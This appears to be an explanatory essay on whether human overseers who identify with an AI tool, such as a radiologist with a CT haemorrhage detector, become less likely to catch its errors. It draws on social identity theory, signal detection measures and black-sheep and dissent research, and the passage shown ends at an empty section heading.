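# Does identifying with an AI tool make human overseers less likely to catch its errors?

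## Social identity, human oversight and what counts as catching an error

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity in which someone who holds the job monitors the system's operation and output, and intervenes when professional judgement, a set criterion or the law calls for it. In one of their examples, a software tool analyses head CT scans, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist looks at the scan and the tool's marks and decides what to do. If the tool misses a bleed and the radiologist accepts its result, the patient may go untreated.

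Now suppose that this radiologist has worked with the tool for two years. She talks about what "we" found on last night's scans, and she bristles when a visitor from another hospital mocks the tool. The question is whether she is now less likely to catch the bleed that it missed. This matters in practice because designers can encourage such attachment on purpose. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) recommends social cues, such as the words "we" and "us", to make people favour an artificial agent, though it also passes on researchers' warnings about these cues.

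Here, an overseer is anyone whose job includes noticing and correcting an AI system's errors. Some overseers are workers, such as a radiologist who uses the tool to produce her own diagnosis and checks the tool along the way. Others are reviewers, such as a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses afterwards and whose job is to check what somebody else produced. Gaube and colleagues treat using a system and overseeing it as roles, so one person can fill both.

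According to the European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), human involvement is "effective" only if it tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) looks for the general conditions of effectiveness, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Roughly, the overseer must be able to change the outcome, know enough to see when to change it, control her own conduct, and want the right thing. A hospital can supply the power and the access by giving her the authority to overrule the tool and a good screen. Her intentions are harder to arrange, and they seem to be where attachment to the tool is most likely to do harm.

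### Social identity theory

The theory behind the worry comes from social psychology. Between 1949 and 1954, Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues ran studies in boys' holiday camps in which groups competed for prizes that only one side could win. The groups became hostile, even where boys on opposite sides had earlier been friends. Sherif argued that real conflicts of interest cause conflict between groups. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, accepted this but objected that it treated identification with one's own group as a by-product of the conflict, when it might itself be a cause.

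Tajfel had by then run what are now known as the minimal group experiments. The experimenters sorted people into two groups at random but told them the sorting was based on a trivial test. Each person then filled in a booklet, dividing sums of money between pairs of other participants identified only by code number and group (member 51 of group X and member 33 of group Y, for example). Nobody could award money to themselves. The members never met, and the groups had no history and no reason for conflict.

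People still favoured their own group. They cared more about the gap between the groups than about their own group's total, and gave up money for their side to beat the other. Fairness also influenced their choices. Michael Billig and Tajfel then told participants that they had been assigned to groups at random. The favouritism persisted, so participants were not simply rewarding people with similar test results.

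Gerard and Hoyt objected in 1974 that the participants were only doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Tajfel and Turner reply that very few participants had any idea of the hypothesis, and that those few did not always act on it. They also ask why a bare hint about "groups" should so dependably produce competition rather than an even split, or a joint effort to get as much money as possible out of the experimenters. Their reply is a good one. It establishes that competition between groups is very easy to set off, but not quite that anyone had come to feel something about group X.

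A larger gap for oversight is that a person dividing money has no right answer to find, whereas the radiologist looking for blood in the skull does. People who favour their own group when dividing money might still read a scan without bias. Another study by Turner comes closer, because it concerned judgements of work. He had 144 male undergraduates discuss an issue in groups of three, supposedly as a test of verbal intelligence, and then rate their own group's performance and that of another group. Arts students, who believed that verbal intelligence mattered for them, favoured their own group's work more than science students did. But these students were judging their own work, and there were no correct ratings to compare theirs with.

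Tajfel and Turner explain such results through social identity, the part of a person's self-image that derives from "the social categories to which he perceives himself as belonging". People want to think well of themselves, and their groups carry prestige or stigma. Because a group's prestige depends on how it compares with others, members have a motive to see their ingroup (the group they count as "us") come out ahead of an outgroup (a group they count as "them"). Tajfel and Turner expect this only when people have made the membership part of their self-concept and the situation invites comparison, on something that matters, with a group worth comparing themselves to. Later researchers have largely given up the hypothesis that favourable comparisons raise individual self-esteem, and they no longer expect strong identification to produce favouritism by itself. Favouritism also tends to increase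 in competitive settings and decrease in cooperative ones.

Tajfel and Turner's definition of a group does not require members to meet, hold linked roles or share interdependent goals. They need only define themselves, and be defined by others, as members. Read strictly, this excludes the CT tool, which does not define itself as anything. But the overseer's judgement is affected by how the overseer sorts people and machines into groups, and *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reports that people apply social expectations, such as those attached to gender, to artificial agents.

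A person belongs to many groups at once. In the 1980s, Turner and his colleagues developed self-categorisation theory to explain when people think of themselves as individuals, when as group members, and as members of which group. Identity salience is how strongly one of a person's identities is active at the moment of judgement, and small things can shift it. *Identification in Organizations* (Ashforth, Harrison and Corley, 2008) describes a survey of school teachers. Those who thought the researchers would compare their answers with those of kindergarten staff identified more strongly with their occupation, while those who expected a comparison with teachers from other types of school identified more strongly with their own organisation. By the same logic, a different identity may be active when a radiologist reads a scan after hearing that a rival hospital's software did better than when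 one reads it after a professional ethics course.

Someone can think as a group member and still disagree with the other members. In *Socially-Minded Intelligence*, Bingley, Haslam and Wiles (2024) argue that people are useful to their groups partly because they can switch between acting as members and acting as individuals, and that someone who breaks with a mistaken consensus may help the group.

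### What identification is, and what it is easily confused with

*Social identity theory and the organization* (Ashforth and Mael, 1989) applied the theory to the workplace. It defines social identification as a perception of oneness with a group of persons. Someone who identifies with a firm experiences its successes and failures as their own. Three years later, Ashforth and Mael published a questionnaire that became a standard instrument. They tested it on 297 alumni of a religious college for men. Respondents rate how much they agree with six statements, including that criticism of the school feels like a personal insult, that they usually say "we" rather than "they" when talking about the school, and that the school's successes are their successes.

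Researchers have since replaced the school with many other kinds of organisation, and one could replace it with the CT tool. The answers would need careful reading. A radiologist who persuaded her hospital to buy the tool may take criticism of it personally because it reflects on her decision, even if she feels no oneness with the tool.

According to Ashforth, Harrison and Corley, the core of identification is that a person considers herself a member of a group, the membership matters to her, and she has feelings about it. They add that identification influences what she thinks and does only when the identity is salient. In *Back to the Future*, written 35 years after their 1989 article, Ashforth and Mael say they would now emphasize cognition less and affect more. An experimenter can give someone a team badge and get the bare thought "I am on the blue team", but this kind of identification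 depends on the situation and ends with the session. The deeper kind, in which the group has become part of how a person sees herself in general, takes longer to form, and Ashforth and colleagues think field studies are more likely to capture it. A radiologist might develop it over two years of working with the same tool, but twenty minutes in a laboratory will not produce it, so a null laboratory result is only weak evidence about radiologists in practice.

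Several neighbouring states can look like identification from outside, and any of them might change how many errors an overseer catches.

Trust is an expectation about performance, and it doesn't require identification. The radiologist may trust the tool as she trusts a thermometer, accepting its reading without feeling that the reading is hers. People can also identify with something they don't trust to perform well, as football fans do when they support a club even though they expect it to lose.

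*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* distinguishes social identity categories from impressions of warmth and competence. It describes a study by McKee and colleagues in which people played a social dilemma (a game that sets private gain against the common good) with artificial agents. How warm and competent an agent seemed predicted which agents people preferred, even after accounting for how well the agents performed. An AI with a pleasant manner can therefore gain some favour even if people don't identify with it.

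Commitment is closer to identification, and researchers do confuse the two. Ashforth and colleagues describe a committed employee as having a positive attitude to an organisation that remains separate from her, while an employee who identifies with it defines herself partly by it. The questionnaires overlap. One well-known commitment item has the employee agree that the organisation's problems feel like her own, which would also fit in an identification scale. Still, results on the two measures can differ. Ashforth and colleagues cite a study in which identification, unlike commitment, was associated with negative emotional experiences, as one would expect if the organisation's setbacks are also the employee's.

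Interdependence depends on how the work is arranged and need not involve any feeling. If the radiologist's bonus depends on how many scans she and the tool clear in a shift, her result depends on the tool's, and she has a reason to accept its output without checking it carefully, whether she thinks of it as a teammate or a nuisance. The minimal group experiments deliberately removed interdependence. Experiments with human–AI teams often leave it in, so a difference in how people treat the AI may come from the pay scheme rather than from identifying with the AI.

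It also matters what the overseer identifies with. She may identify with the tool itself, though this is perhaps the least likely. She may identify with the team, which the ward understands to be four radiologists and the software. She may also identify with the hospital that bought the tool and announced it to the press, or with her profession, whose standing depends on radiologists seeing what machines miss. These attachments can lead her to respond differently to the same scan. Even one attachment can have opposite effects. An employee who identifies strongly with the hospital might be slow to report a fault because the report would embarrass it, or quick to report the fault before it harms a patient and causes greater embarrassment. A finding that identification raises or lowers error-catching is therefore hard to use without knowing what the people in the study identified with.

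### Looking, noticing, judging, reporting

Catching an error involves at least four steps, and an overseer can fail at any of them. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a search for cues, which must be available and which the overseer must detect and interpret correctly. She must then be able and willing to intervene. Their scheme fits the radiologist well.

She first has to open the scan itself and look over the regions that the tool did not highlight. Whether she does this depends partly on her and partly on her department, which can hide the relevant information, deliver it late or scatter it across several systems.

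She may look straight at the bleed and still not notice it because the interface draws her attention elsewhere, she has nine seconds per image, or nobody trained her to search that part of the brain. Gaube and colleagues also count motivation among the things that affect noticing.

If she does notice a faint bright patch, she has to judge whether it is blood or an artefact, and whether the tool's low probability is an error or information she should defer to. Her judgement depends partly on her prior beliefs, her experience and how bad she thinks each kind of mistake would be. It can also be unclear what counts as an error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use the word for both inaccurate and unfair outputs, and point out that somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can detect unfairness. A later scan may settle whether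 there was a haemorrhage, but there may be no way to settle whether a hiring recommendation was an error.

Finally, the overseer has to report the error or override the output. A radiologist can be confident that the tool is wrong and still not act, because she lacks the authority, because the form takes ten minutes, or because she expects somebody else to deal with it. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that neither would act because they shared the responsibility.

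All four failures look the same from outside, because in each case a wrong output went through and nobody flagged it. Identification might affect any of the steps. It might make the radiologist less inclined to look for errors, or it might only make her reluctant to report the ones she notices, and the remedies would be quite different.

### Counting catches and false alarms

Signal detection theory is the usual way to separate some of these things. Psychologists adopted it from statistics in the 1950s to study how people tell a faint signal from noise. Langer and colleagues propose using it for the oversight of AI, and *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments that applied it to people validating information an AI had extracted. Changing what participants learned before the task, or how the information looked during it, affected how well they detected errors.

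The theory needs both the catch rate, which is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of its correct outputs that she flags. Neither means much alone, since an overseer who flags everything has a perfect catch rate but doesn't distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones.

Imagine that every output leaves the overseer with some amount of doubt. Wrong outputs leave more doubt on average than correct ones, but the two overlap: some errors look fine and some good answers look odd. She flags an output when her doubt passes a certain level. Two things can then vary independently, how far apart the wrong and the correct outputs lie in her mind, and where she sets the level. The distance between them is her sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), and the level is her flagging threshold, written c:

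d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means she cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones. A c of 0 puts her threshold halfway between the two kinds of output, and a positive c means she needs more doubt than that before she flags an output. The formulas assume that doubt follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of output. They don't work when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, so researchers apply small standard corrections in those cases. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the methods in full.

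In a hypothetical example, an AI produces 200 outputs, 40 of them wrong, and three overseers each check all 200. Overseer A flags 24 of the wrong outputs and 16 of the 160 correct ones. Her catch rate is 24/40, or 0.60, and her false-alarm rate is 16/160, or 0.10. The corresponding z-values are 0.25 and −1.28, which give a d′ of about 1.53 and a c of about 0.51. The rest of the table shows the same calculations for the other two overseers.

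| Overseer | Wrong outputs flagged (of 40) | Correct outputs flagged (of 160) | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 16 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 84% |
| B | 16 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.0375 | 1.53 | 1.02 | 85% |
| C | 16 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 0.77 | 80% |

B and C miss the same number of errors, 24 out of 40, and a study that reported only catch rates would treat them as the same case. They are not. B can tell wrong outputs from correct ones exactly as well as A can, but she has become reluctant to accuse, and flags only what looks very bad. C has stopped looking well. Her false alarms are as frequent as A's, so she is no more timid about flagging good outputs, but her flags no longer land on the errors as often. (Her c is higher than A's as well, because the midpoint from which c is measured moves when d′ shrinks. The two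 numbers have to be read together.)

Overall accuracy is misleading here because it ranks B first. She raises ten fewer false alarms than A but misses eight more errors, for a net gain of two correct decisions. A is the better overseer if a missed error does more than 1.25 times as much harm as a false alarm, as it surely does in radiology. When most outputs are correct, accuracy mainly measures agreement with the machine, so a person who approved all 200 outputs without reading them would match C's 80%.

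d′ and c can also be misleading. Suppose that A gets busy, checks half of the outputs as carefully as before and approves the other half unread. She would then flag about 12 wrong outputs and 8 correct ones, for a d′ of about 1.12 and a c of about 1.08. She would seem less perceptive and more reluctant to flag outputs, although she had only skipped half the work. Similarly, an overseer who spots an error but keeps quiet about it would simply appear to have a high threshold for flagging. To tell which of the four steps failed, a researcher needs evidence besides the flags, such as a log of what the overseer opened or a private answer about what she thought. Even so, d′ and c are a large improvement on the catch rate alone. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make a similar case in *Beyond detection rate* for research on vigilance, where the old question is why people detect less the longer they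 keep watch.

There are three positions in the dispute. The loyalty view is that identification with the AI lowers the catch rate, because overseers judge the AI's work as leniently as people tend to judge their own side. The scrutiny view is that identification with the AI's group can raise the catch rate, because members have more reason than outsiders to care whether the group's work is right. The reliance view is that trust, effort, skill and incentives explain missed errors without identification. For example, automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it carefully, affects even people who feel nothing for the machine.

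## The case that identification makes overseers miss or excuse errors

The strongest version of the loyalty view concerns an honest, competent radiologist who wants to find every bleed. Her attachment to the CT tool does its damage early, by changing how much weight she gives the tool's answer, how hard she looks for herself and how she explains a miss. Loyalty in the everyday sense affects only the last step, when she decides whether to report the miss.

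### Why an ingroup answer counts as evidence

Suppose an overseer notices a faint bright patch on a scan, but the tool puts the probability of haemorrhage at 3%. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons why people give way in disagreements like this. Under informational influence, a person treats the other party's answer as evidence about the question. Under normative influence, a person goes along to win approval or avoid disapproval, and may privately keep their own opinion. On this account, group pressure is mostly normative.

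Turner rejected the division. *Social Influence and Group Identity* (Spears, 2021), a review of this research, explains that people expect those they class with themselves to see the world as they do. Disagreement from a fellow member therefore puzzles them in a way that disagreement from an outsider doesn't, and one possible explanation is that they are wrong themselves. Turner called the result referent informational influence. People accept the ingroup's answer privately as well as publicly, because they trust the group to be a valid source on the question. This happens at the judging step, when the radiologist has already noticed the patch and talks herself out of it. If she had thought of the tool as a gadget that a vendor forced on the department, its 3% would have bothered her less.

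If the tool has a good record on faint patches, she should become less sure of what she saw. The loyalty view is right only if group membership makes her trust the tool more than its record justifies. A researcher can't easily measure that extra trust without knowing how accurate the tool is and how accurate she believes it to be.

Spears's account is broad enough to include software among the things whose agreement she expects. He imagines someone alone in a forest who sees a rabbit bolt from something out of sight. It would be sensible to run too, and he suggests that an identity process might be at work even here, since tigers prey on both people and rabbits. The CT tool easily meets that standard. But the example also creates a problem for the loyalty view, because a person can treat the rabbit's flight as a warning without identifying with rabbits. If the response is explained by the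 belief that another party can detect what I want to detect, a defender of the reliance view will call that belief trust and leave identification out.

Spears would answer that the strength of identification matters. He reports that people who identified strongly with a group were more likely to follow its norms on recycling waste. The identity also has to be relevant to the question. He describes an experiment by Lea and colleagues in which groups of two British and two Dutch people, one man and one woman from each country, discussed several topics. Their views diverged by nationality on whether British food is bad, and by sex on whether television should show more sport. So a radiologist's attachment to "our team" should sway her reading of a scan only when that team seems relevant to reading scans.

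*Knowing what to think by knowing who you are* (Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues, including Turner, 1990) reports the classic direct test. In one experiment, people estimated how far a point of light moved in a dark room, though the light was still and its movement was an optical illusion. The more salient it was that confederates (assistants posing as participants) belonged to a different category, the less they influenced the estimates. In another experiment, on group discussion, drawing attention to the difference between two subgroups kept their opinions from converging. Both results fit the theory, but they concern agreement rather than accuracy. Because the light never moved, no estimate of its movement was meaningfully better than another.

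Their remaining experiment did have right answers. It used a version of Solomon Asch's line-judgement task, in which a participant says which of three lines matches a fourth after hearing several confederates give the same wrong answer. According to Knowt's *Abrams et al. (1990)* (2025), a set of student revision notes, the participants were 50 psychology students, and the three confederates were introduced as students of either psychology or ancient history. The confederates were unanimously wrong on nine of the 18 trials. Some participants answered aloud and others wrote their answers down. Overall, 32% of answers followed the confederates' error. Participants conformed most when they answered aloud in front of fellow psychology students and least when they answered aloud in front of history students. When they answered privately, the confederates' subject made little difference.

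That last result is hard for Turner to explain. If people come to believe the ingroup's answer, they should also give it in private. Abrams and colleagues found instead that ingroup influence fell when answers were private, which suggests that much of it changed what people reported and not what they judged. The evidence is not decisive, because with 50 students in four conditions, or about a dozen in each, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Participants also said they felt less certain when ingroup confederates contradicted them than when outgroup confederates did, so their judgement had been affected in some way. The lines were also easy to judge. *The line between conformity and resistance* (Jetten and Hornsey, 2014), which re-examines Asch's original studies, reports that people judging the lines alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. Some of Asch's participants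 thought the majority was wrong but went along to avoid looking foolish, while others decided that they themselves were seeing an illusion. Across the studies, participants dissented about twice for every time they conformed.

A patch on a CT scan is more ambiguous than a line on a card, so it leaves more room for influence on what a person privately believes. Who is watching also matters. A radiologist working alone with the tool at night has no one to please, unless the department logs every override and colleagues who like the tool read the log.

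In experiments published in 1990, David Wilder found another reason people are influenced by their own group. They tend to assume that its members reached their opinions independently, while they see an outgroup as a block. Four colleagues who agree therefore count as four pieces of evidence, while four outsiders count as little more than one. Wilder measured persuasion, not errors, but an overseer who made the same assumption about several copies of one AI model would be counting a single opinion several times.

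### Presuming competence and checking less

If ingroup answers are probably right, checking them seems like a poor use of time. The radiologist who thinks this way opens fewer full scans and spends less time on regions the tool left unmarked, so she fails at the looking step. When she does open a scan, she may search it less carefully than she otherwise would and miss the patch. She would then see no disagreement to resolve. By contrast, Asch's participants saw the lines for themselves, and when the group contradicted them, they squinted, changed position and looked again.

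In *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles*, Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues (2014) offer the best evidence that similarity between people can lower the quality of checking. They randomly assigned 180 people in Southeast Asia and North America to 30 experimental stock markets of six traders each. In 16 markets, all six traders came from the dominant local ethnic group. In the other 14, at least one trader belonged to a minority. The traders saw one another in a waiting room before going to separate cubicles. Everyone had the information needed to calculate the stocks' true value. They traded for real money over ten rounds and could see every bid and offer, but not who had made it.

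Prices matched true values 58% better in the diverse markets. Skill does not explain the gap, because Levine and colleagues tested everyone individually before trading and found no difference. Once trading started, accuracy rose in the diverse markets and fell in the homogeneous ones. Traders in the homogeneous markets were more likely to accept offers, especially offers far from true value. Levine and colleagues conclude that people trust the decisions of others like themselves too much and scrutinise them less. They also cite an experiment in which students who expected to join an ethnically diverse discussion read the material more thoroughly beforehand. This is about as close as this literature gets to testing how carefully people look.

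This study is unusually valuable here because it measured pricing errors against a known value. But it varied shared ethnicity and did not measure identification. Because the offers were anonymous, traders in a diverse market could not be more lenient towards offers from their own group. Levine and colleagues themselves say that the mere presence of minority traders altered how everyone in the market decided. The result could equally mean that diversity made traders more alert or that similarity made them less so. Traders who buy above true value may also know that the price is too high and expect to resell at a higher one, a motive that a radiologist who accepts a missed bleed does not have.

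In a 2004 study of 71 self-managing teams of MBA students, Claus Langfred found that members of high-trust teams monitored one another less. When they also had a lot of individual autonomy, the team performed worse. The study did not measure identification or whether teammates caught errors. Its result supports the loyalty view only if identification increases trust, which is plausible, but it fits the reliance view without that assumption.

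### Excusing the miss, and keeping quiet about it

Identification may also lead overseers to excuse errors they have seen. Social psychologists have long held that people explain their own group's behaviour more kindly than other groups'. In a 1974 study, Donald Taylor and Vaishna Jaggi asked Hindu office clerks in India to explain good and bad behaviour by Hindu and Muslim characters. The clerks tended to attribute a Hindu's good behaviour to his character and his bad behaviour to circumstances, and were much less generous to Muslims. The clerks had no errors to catch, however, and the study relied on group memberships that already existed.

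On this view, a radiologist attached to the CT tool who finds a bleed it missed assumes that the patient moved or that the scanner was badly calibrated that night, while a detached colleague concludes that the tool is poor at detecting bleeds close to the skull. Both might correct the error, but only the colleague then looks for similar misses. The radiologist has learned nothing about the tool and gives it the same benefit of the doubt on the next doubtful scan. Over two years, this could matter more than any single lenient judgement. It might also keep errors out of the records, since a miss that she blames on the scanner doesn't seem like something to report about the tool. Sometimes the patient did move, so blaming the circumstances is a bias only if she does it more often than the facts warrant.

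Identification can also make errors harder to report. If the tool's failures feel like the radiologist's own, reporting one hurts her a little. According to *The Dark Side of Organizational Identification*, people who identify strongly with an organisation do what they can to protect it from threats. The same defensiveness might make her dismiss outside critics of the tool. A separate literature covers a related worry about auditors who grow close to their clients.

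The main evidence for this step comes from research on unethical pro-organizational behavior, which is misconduct by employees that might benefit their employer, such as hiding damaging information from the public. In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) predicted that employees who identified more strongly with their organisation would do more of it. In two field studies, this held only for employees who also believed strongly in returning favours. The researchers were surprised that identification alone did not predict misconduct, according to *Why employees do bad things for companies they love*, an account from BYU, the university of one of the researchers.

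Later studies do find a small link between identification and such misconduct. Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations*, combined 31 samples with 8,861 participants and estimated the correlation at 0.19, which means the two share less than 4% of their variation. Loyalty may not be the main motive. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024), another meta-analysis, found that traits and attitudes connected with self-interest had an average correlation of 0.33 with the misconduct, compared with 0.09 for those connected with wanting to help the employer.

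Unlike the studies on markets and teams, these studies measure identification, but they relate it to misconduct rather than missed errors. The misconduct mostly benefits the organisation at somebody else's expense, whereas a missed bleed usually benefits nobody. A radiologist devoted to the hospital might hide the tool's failures from a journalist and still report every one of them to her head of department. *Relationship between organizational identification and employee voice*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies, found that people who identify more with their organisation speak up more at work. The loyalty view is more plausible if she identifies with the tool or its champions rather than with the hospital. *Re-examine the influence of organizational identification on unethical pro-supervisor behavior* makes a parallel point about people, that when employees cover up a supervisor's mistakes,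 the organisation loses the chance to correct them.

### What the loyalty view predicts for AI

None of these studies measured both how strongly people identified with a party and how many of that party's errors they caught, so the prediction for AI is an extrapolation. The prediction is that among equally skilled overseers who check the same outputs from the same AI and hold the same beliefs about its accuracy, those who identify with it more will catch fewer of its errors, mainly because they will need stronger evidence before flagging one. They will therefore also raise fewer false alarms, and their ability to tell errors from correct outputs will be about the same. The gap in catch rates will be widest for ambiguous errors.

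"Ambiguous" needs some care. Suppose that identification turns an overseer like the hypothetical A into one like B, who was just as sensitive but needed half a standard deviation more doubt before flagging. The effect on different kinds of output follows from the bell curve:

| Kind of output | Average doubt, in standard deviations above a correct output | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|---|
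| Glaring error | 3.5 | 99% | 96% |
| Ambiguous error | 1.53 | 60% | 40% |
| Nearly invisible error | 0.2 | 14% | 6% |
| Correct output | 0 | 10% | 4% |

A change in threshold does the most harm when the overseer has noticed something and could go either way. It hardly affects whether overseers catch glaring errors, which raise enough doubt to pass either threshold, or errors that almost nobody catches anyway. An experiment that used only blatant errors might therefore find no effect of identification even if the loyalty view were true.

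A pure change in threshold could also explain Levine and colleagues' market experiment, where the gap between homogeneous and diverse markets grew as offers moved further from true value. The gap in the table also grows at first, from 8 points to 20, before it shrinks to 3. The traders' worst offers may have fallen in the middle of the range, wrong enough to raise a doubt but not wrong enough for everyone to refuse them. The result would count against this explanation only if the gap stayed wide for prices that any trader could see were absurd.

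Identification could also make overseers miss errors without raising their threshold for flagging them. An overseer who assumes the AI is competent and stops opening scans will miss glaring errors as well as ambiguous ones, and her measured sensitivity will fall. If identification does harm this way, lowering her threshold by reminding her to flag anything doubtful will achieve little, because she has no doubts about scans she hasn't looked at.

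## The case that identification makes overseers stricter

According to the scrutiny view, a radiologist who identifies with an AI tool has more reason than a temporary replacement to look for its errors, and less patience when she finds one, because its failures are partly her own. If the tool misses a bleed, she will have to hear about it at the monthly meeting, in front of surgeons who never wanted the software. The replacement can forget the mistake once she leaves. How much a missed bleed would bother the radiologist partly determines whether she opens the scans that the tool marked as clear.

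### The black sheep effect

In 1988 Marques, Yzerbyt and Leyens described the black sheep effect, in which people judge a bad member of their own group more harshly than an equally bad outsider. *Protecting the Ingroup* (Coull, Yzerbyt and colleagues, 2001) summarises the original experiments. In the first, participants judged a likable, neutral or unlikable person who was either Belgian, like them, or North African. They rated the likable Belgian above the likable North African, but the unlikable Belgian below the unlikable North African. In a follow-up experiment, this happened only for qualities that helped to define the ingroup. Participants were no more extreme about their own group than about the other when judging equally desirable or undesirable qualities that did not define it.

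The usual explanation is that a bad member threatens the group's reputation, and the others protect that reputation by treating him as an exception. Marques and his colleagues therefore saw the harshness as a "sophisticated form of ingroup favoritism". On this account, if the radiologist's department prides itself on catching bleeds, she will be hard on the tool for missing one, but she may not care that it writes clumsy reports.

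Likability is a long way from the quality of someone's work. Marques and Yzerbyt came closer when they had law students judge good and bad speeches, supposedly by a law student or a student of French, and found the same pattern. Lewis and Sherman (2010), in *Perceived Entitativity and the Black-Sheep Effect*, used essays. Their 53 participants, all members of American fraternities or sororities, each graded two essays on a nine-point scale. Some read well-written editorials. Others read versions that the researchers had filled with spelling and grammar mistakes and made partly incoherent. A cover sheet showed that one author belonged to the reader's own group and the other did not. For some readers the group was their fraternity or sorority, and for others it was their section of a large psychology course. The average grades were:

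| Supposed author | Good essay | Bad essay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own fraternity or sorority | 6.07 | 1.38 | 4.69 |
| Another fraternity or sorority | 4.79 | 1.92 | 2.87 |
| Own course section | 5.38 | 3.07 | 2.31 |
| Another course section | 5.92 | 2.93 | 2.99 |

Readers judged bad work from their own group more harshly than bad work from outsiders only when the group was a fraternity or sorority. Lewis and Sherman explain this by entitativity, the degree to which people see a group as a single unit. Work teams tend to have a fair amount of it, so a radiology team might show this black sheep effect, while a group like "hospitals that use this software" might not.

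The last column offers tentative support for the scrutiny view. Readers put almost five points between good and bad essays when the author came from their own fraternity or sorority, and less than three when the author was an outsider. The wider gap could mean they were better at telling good work from bad, in which case identification might raise an overseer's sensitivity. But each student saw only good essays or only bad ones, and using more of the scale would also widen the gap. The harshness itself was about half a point, and the statistical test of the whole pattern narrowly missed the conventional cut-off (p = 0.056). The researchers also made the bad essays unmistakably bad, so readers didn't have to find the errors.

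Unlike Lewis and Sherman, Coull and colleagues measured how strongly their participants identified with a group. They asked 63 Belgian psychology students how much they identified with psychologists, then showed them descriptions of four psychotherapists. Three were good, and the fourth interrupted his patients and mixed up their records. While the students read, a tape played facts about Andorra, and the students later took a quiz on them. Strong identifiers rated the bad therapist 2.70 out of 9, while weak identifiers rated him 3.48. Strong identifiers also remembered less of what they heard while reading about him. They answered 38% of those questions correctly, compared with 47% for facts played while they read about a good therapist. Weak identifiers showed no reliable difference.

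Strong identifiers seem to have paid more attention to the bad case, as the scrutiny view requires, but the difference was less than one question out of eight. Because the students' opinion of psychologists in general did not suffer, Coull and colleagues think they were working out why this man was not a typical psychologist. A radiologist who did the same would study the missed bleed closely and conclude that it was a rare exception, which is close to the excuse the loyalty view predicts she would make.

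An overseer who identifies with a tool might find it harder to excuse a second miss. In *Offenders’ Group Membership Moderates the Effect of Criminal History on Punishment Severity*, 86 students read about a fellow student who had hidden library books. They wanted to punish a repeat offender more harshly than a first-time one if he belonged to their own group, but his record made no difference if he was an outsider. *Exemplary Self-Discipline, Leniency towards Others* reports that after a breach, people are less ready to restore trust in an ingroup member than in an outsider. Both results suggest that the overseer expects more of the tool and is angrier when it fails again, which counts against the idea that she keeps giving it the benefit of the doubt.

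In the most lifelike of these experiments, reported in *Black sheep and expectancy violation*, white participants actually played a game with a Black or white partner who contributed to the team's success or failure. They judged the white partner more extremely, though the difference was reliable only when the partner played badly. Like the radiologist, participants stood to lose something if their partner failed. This also weakens the evidence, because a failure that harms people may annoy them whether or not they identify with whoever caused it. Race also brings in motives that have nothing to do with teams.

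Identification may not be what makes overseers stricter. In *Intragroup Judgements of Norm Violators Under the Threat of COVID-19*, Sinclair-Thompson and Hunter (2026) asked New Zealand students to rate compatriots who kept or broke pandemic rules. In the first study, of 258 students, rule-keepers averaged 6.70 out of 9 and rule-breakers 4.37. How strongly students identified as New Zealanders did not predict the gap after controlling for the study's other measures. Belief in the rules did predict it, and a second study narrowed this to beliefs about how people ought to behave. The students rated no foreigners, so the research cannot show whether they judged compatriots more harshly than foreigners. But it suggests that if the radiologist is strict with the tool, the reason may be her standards for reading scans more than her identification with it.

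### Dissent for the group's sake

Suppose the department has a habit of accepting any result below 5% without opening the full scan. In *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (2008), the psychologist Dominic Packer set out the normative conflict model, which explains who would challenge such a habit. People who identify strongly with a group usually conform to its norms, but they are likely to challenge a norm they come to believe harms the group, because they care what happens to it. Packer calls this dissent and separates it from disengagement, in which people break a norm because they are distancing themselves from the group. A weakly attached radiologist might open the full scans on her own shifts and never mention it, while a strongly attached one who thought the habit was harming the department might try to get everyone to abandon it.

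*Loyal Deviance* (Packer and Chasteen, 2010) reports four tests. In the first, people recalled disagreements within their groups, and strong identifiers said they had spoken up for the group's sake. In two experiments, people then reflected on how a norm could harm either their group or individuals. Strong identifiers became willing to dissent only after thinking about harm to the group. The last study found the same pattern in opinions people expressed in what they believed was an online chat room. *Loyal rebels?* (2017) tested the model in the workplace. Among working adults, identification was associated with constructive deviance, which is rule-breaking meant to help the organisation, only when the conflict between the organisation's norms and a better standard made people very uncomfortable.

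A single successful dissenter could do more good than a year of careful reading, since abandoning the 5% habit would change how everyone checks. But the model also partly supports the loyalty view, because strong identifiers are the most likely to follow the habit until somebody sees the harm. A department of devoted radiologists could take a long time to discover that it trusts the tool too much, but then act quickly once it knows. If Packer and Chasteen are right, telling them that the habit takes up their own time or exposes them to lawsuits might achieve little, and they would need to hear how it harms the department or its patients.

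### Reading the group's arguments closely

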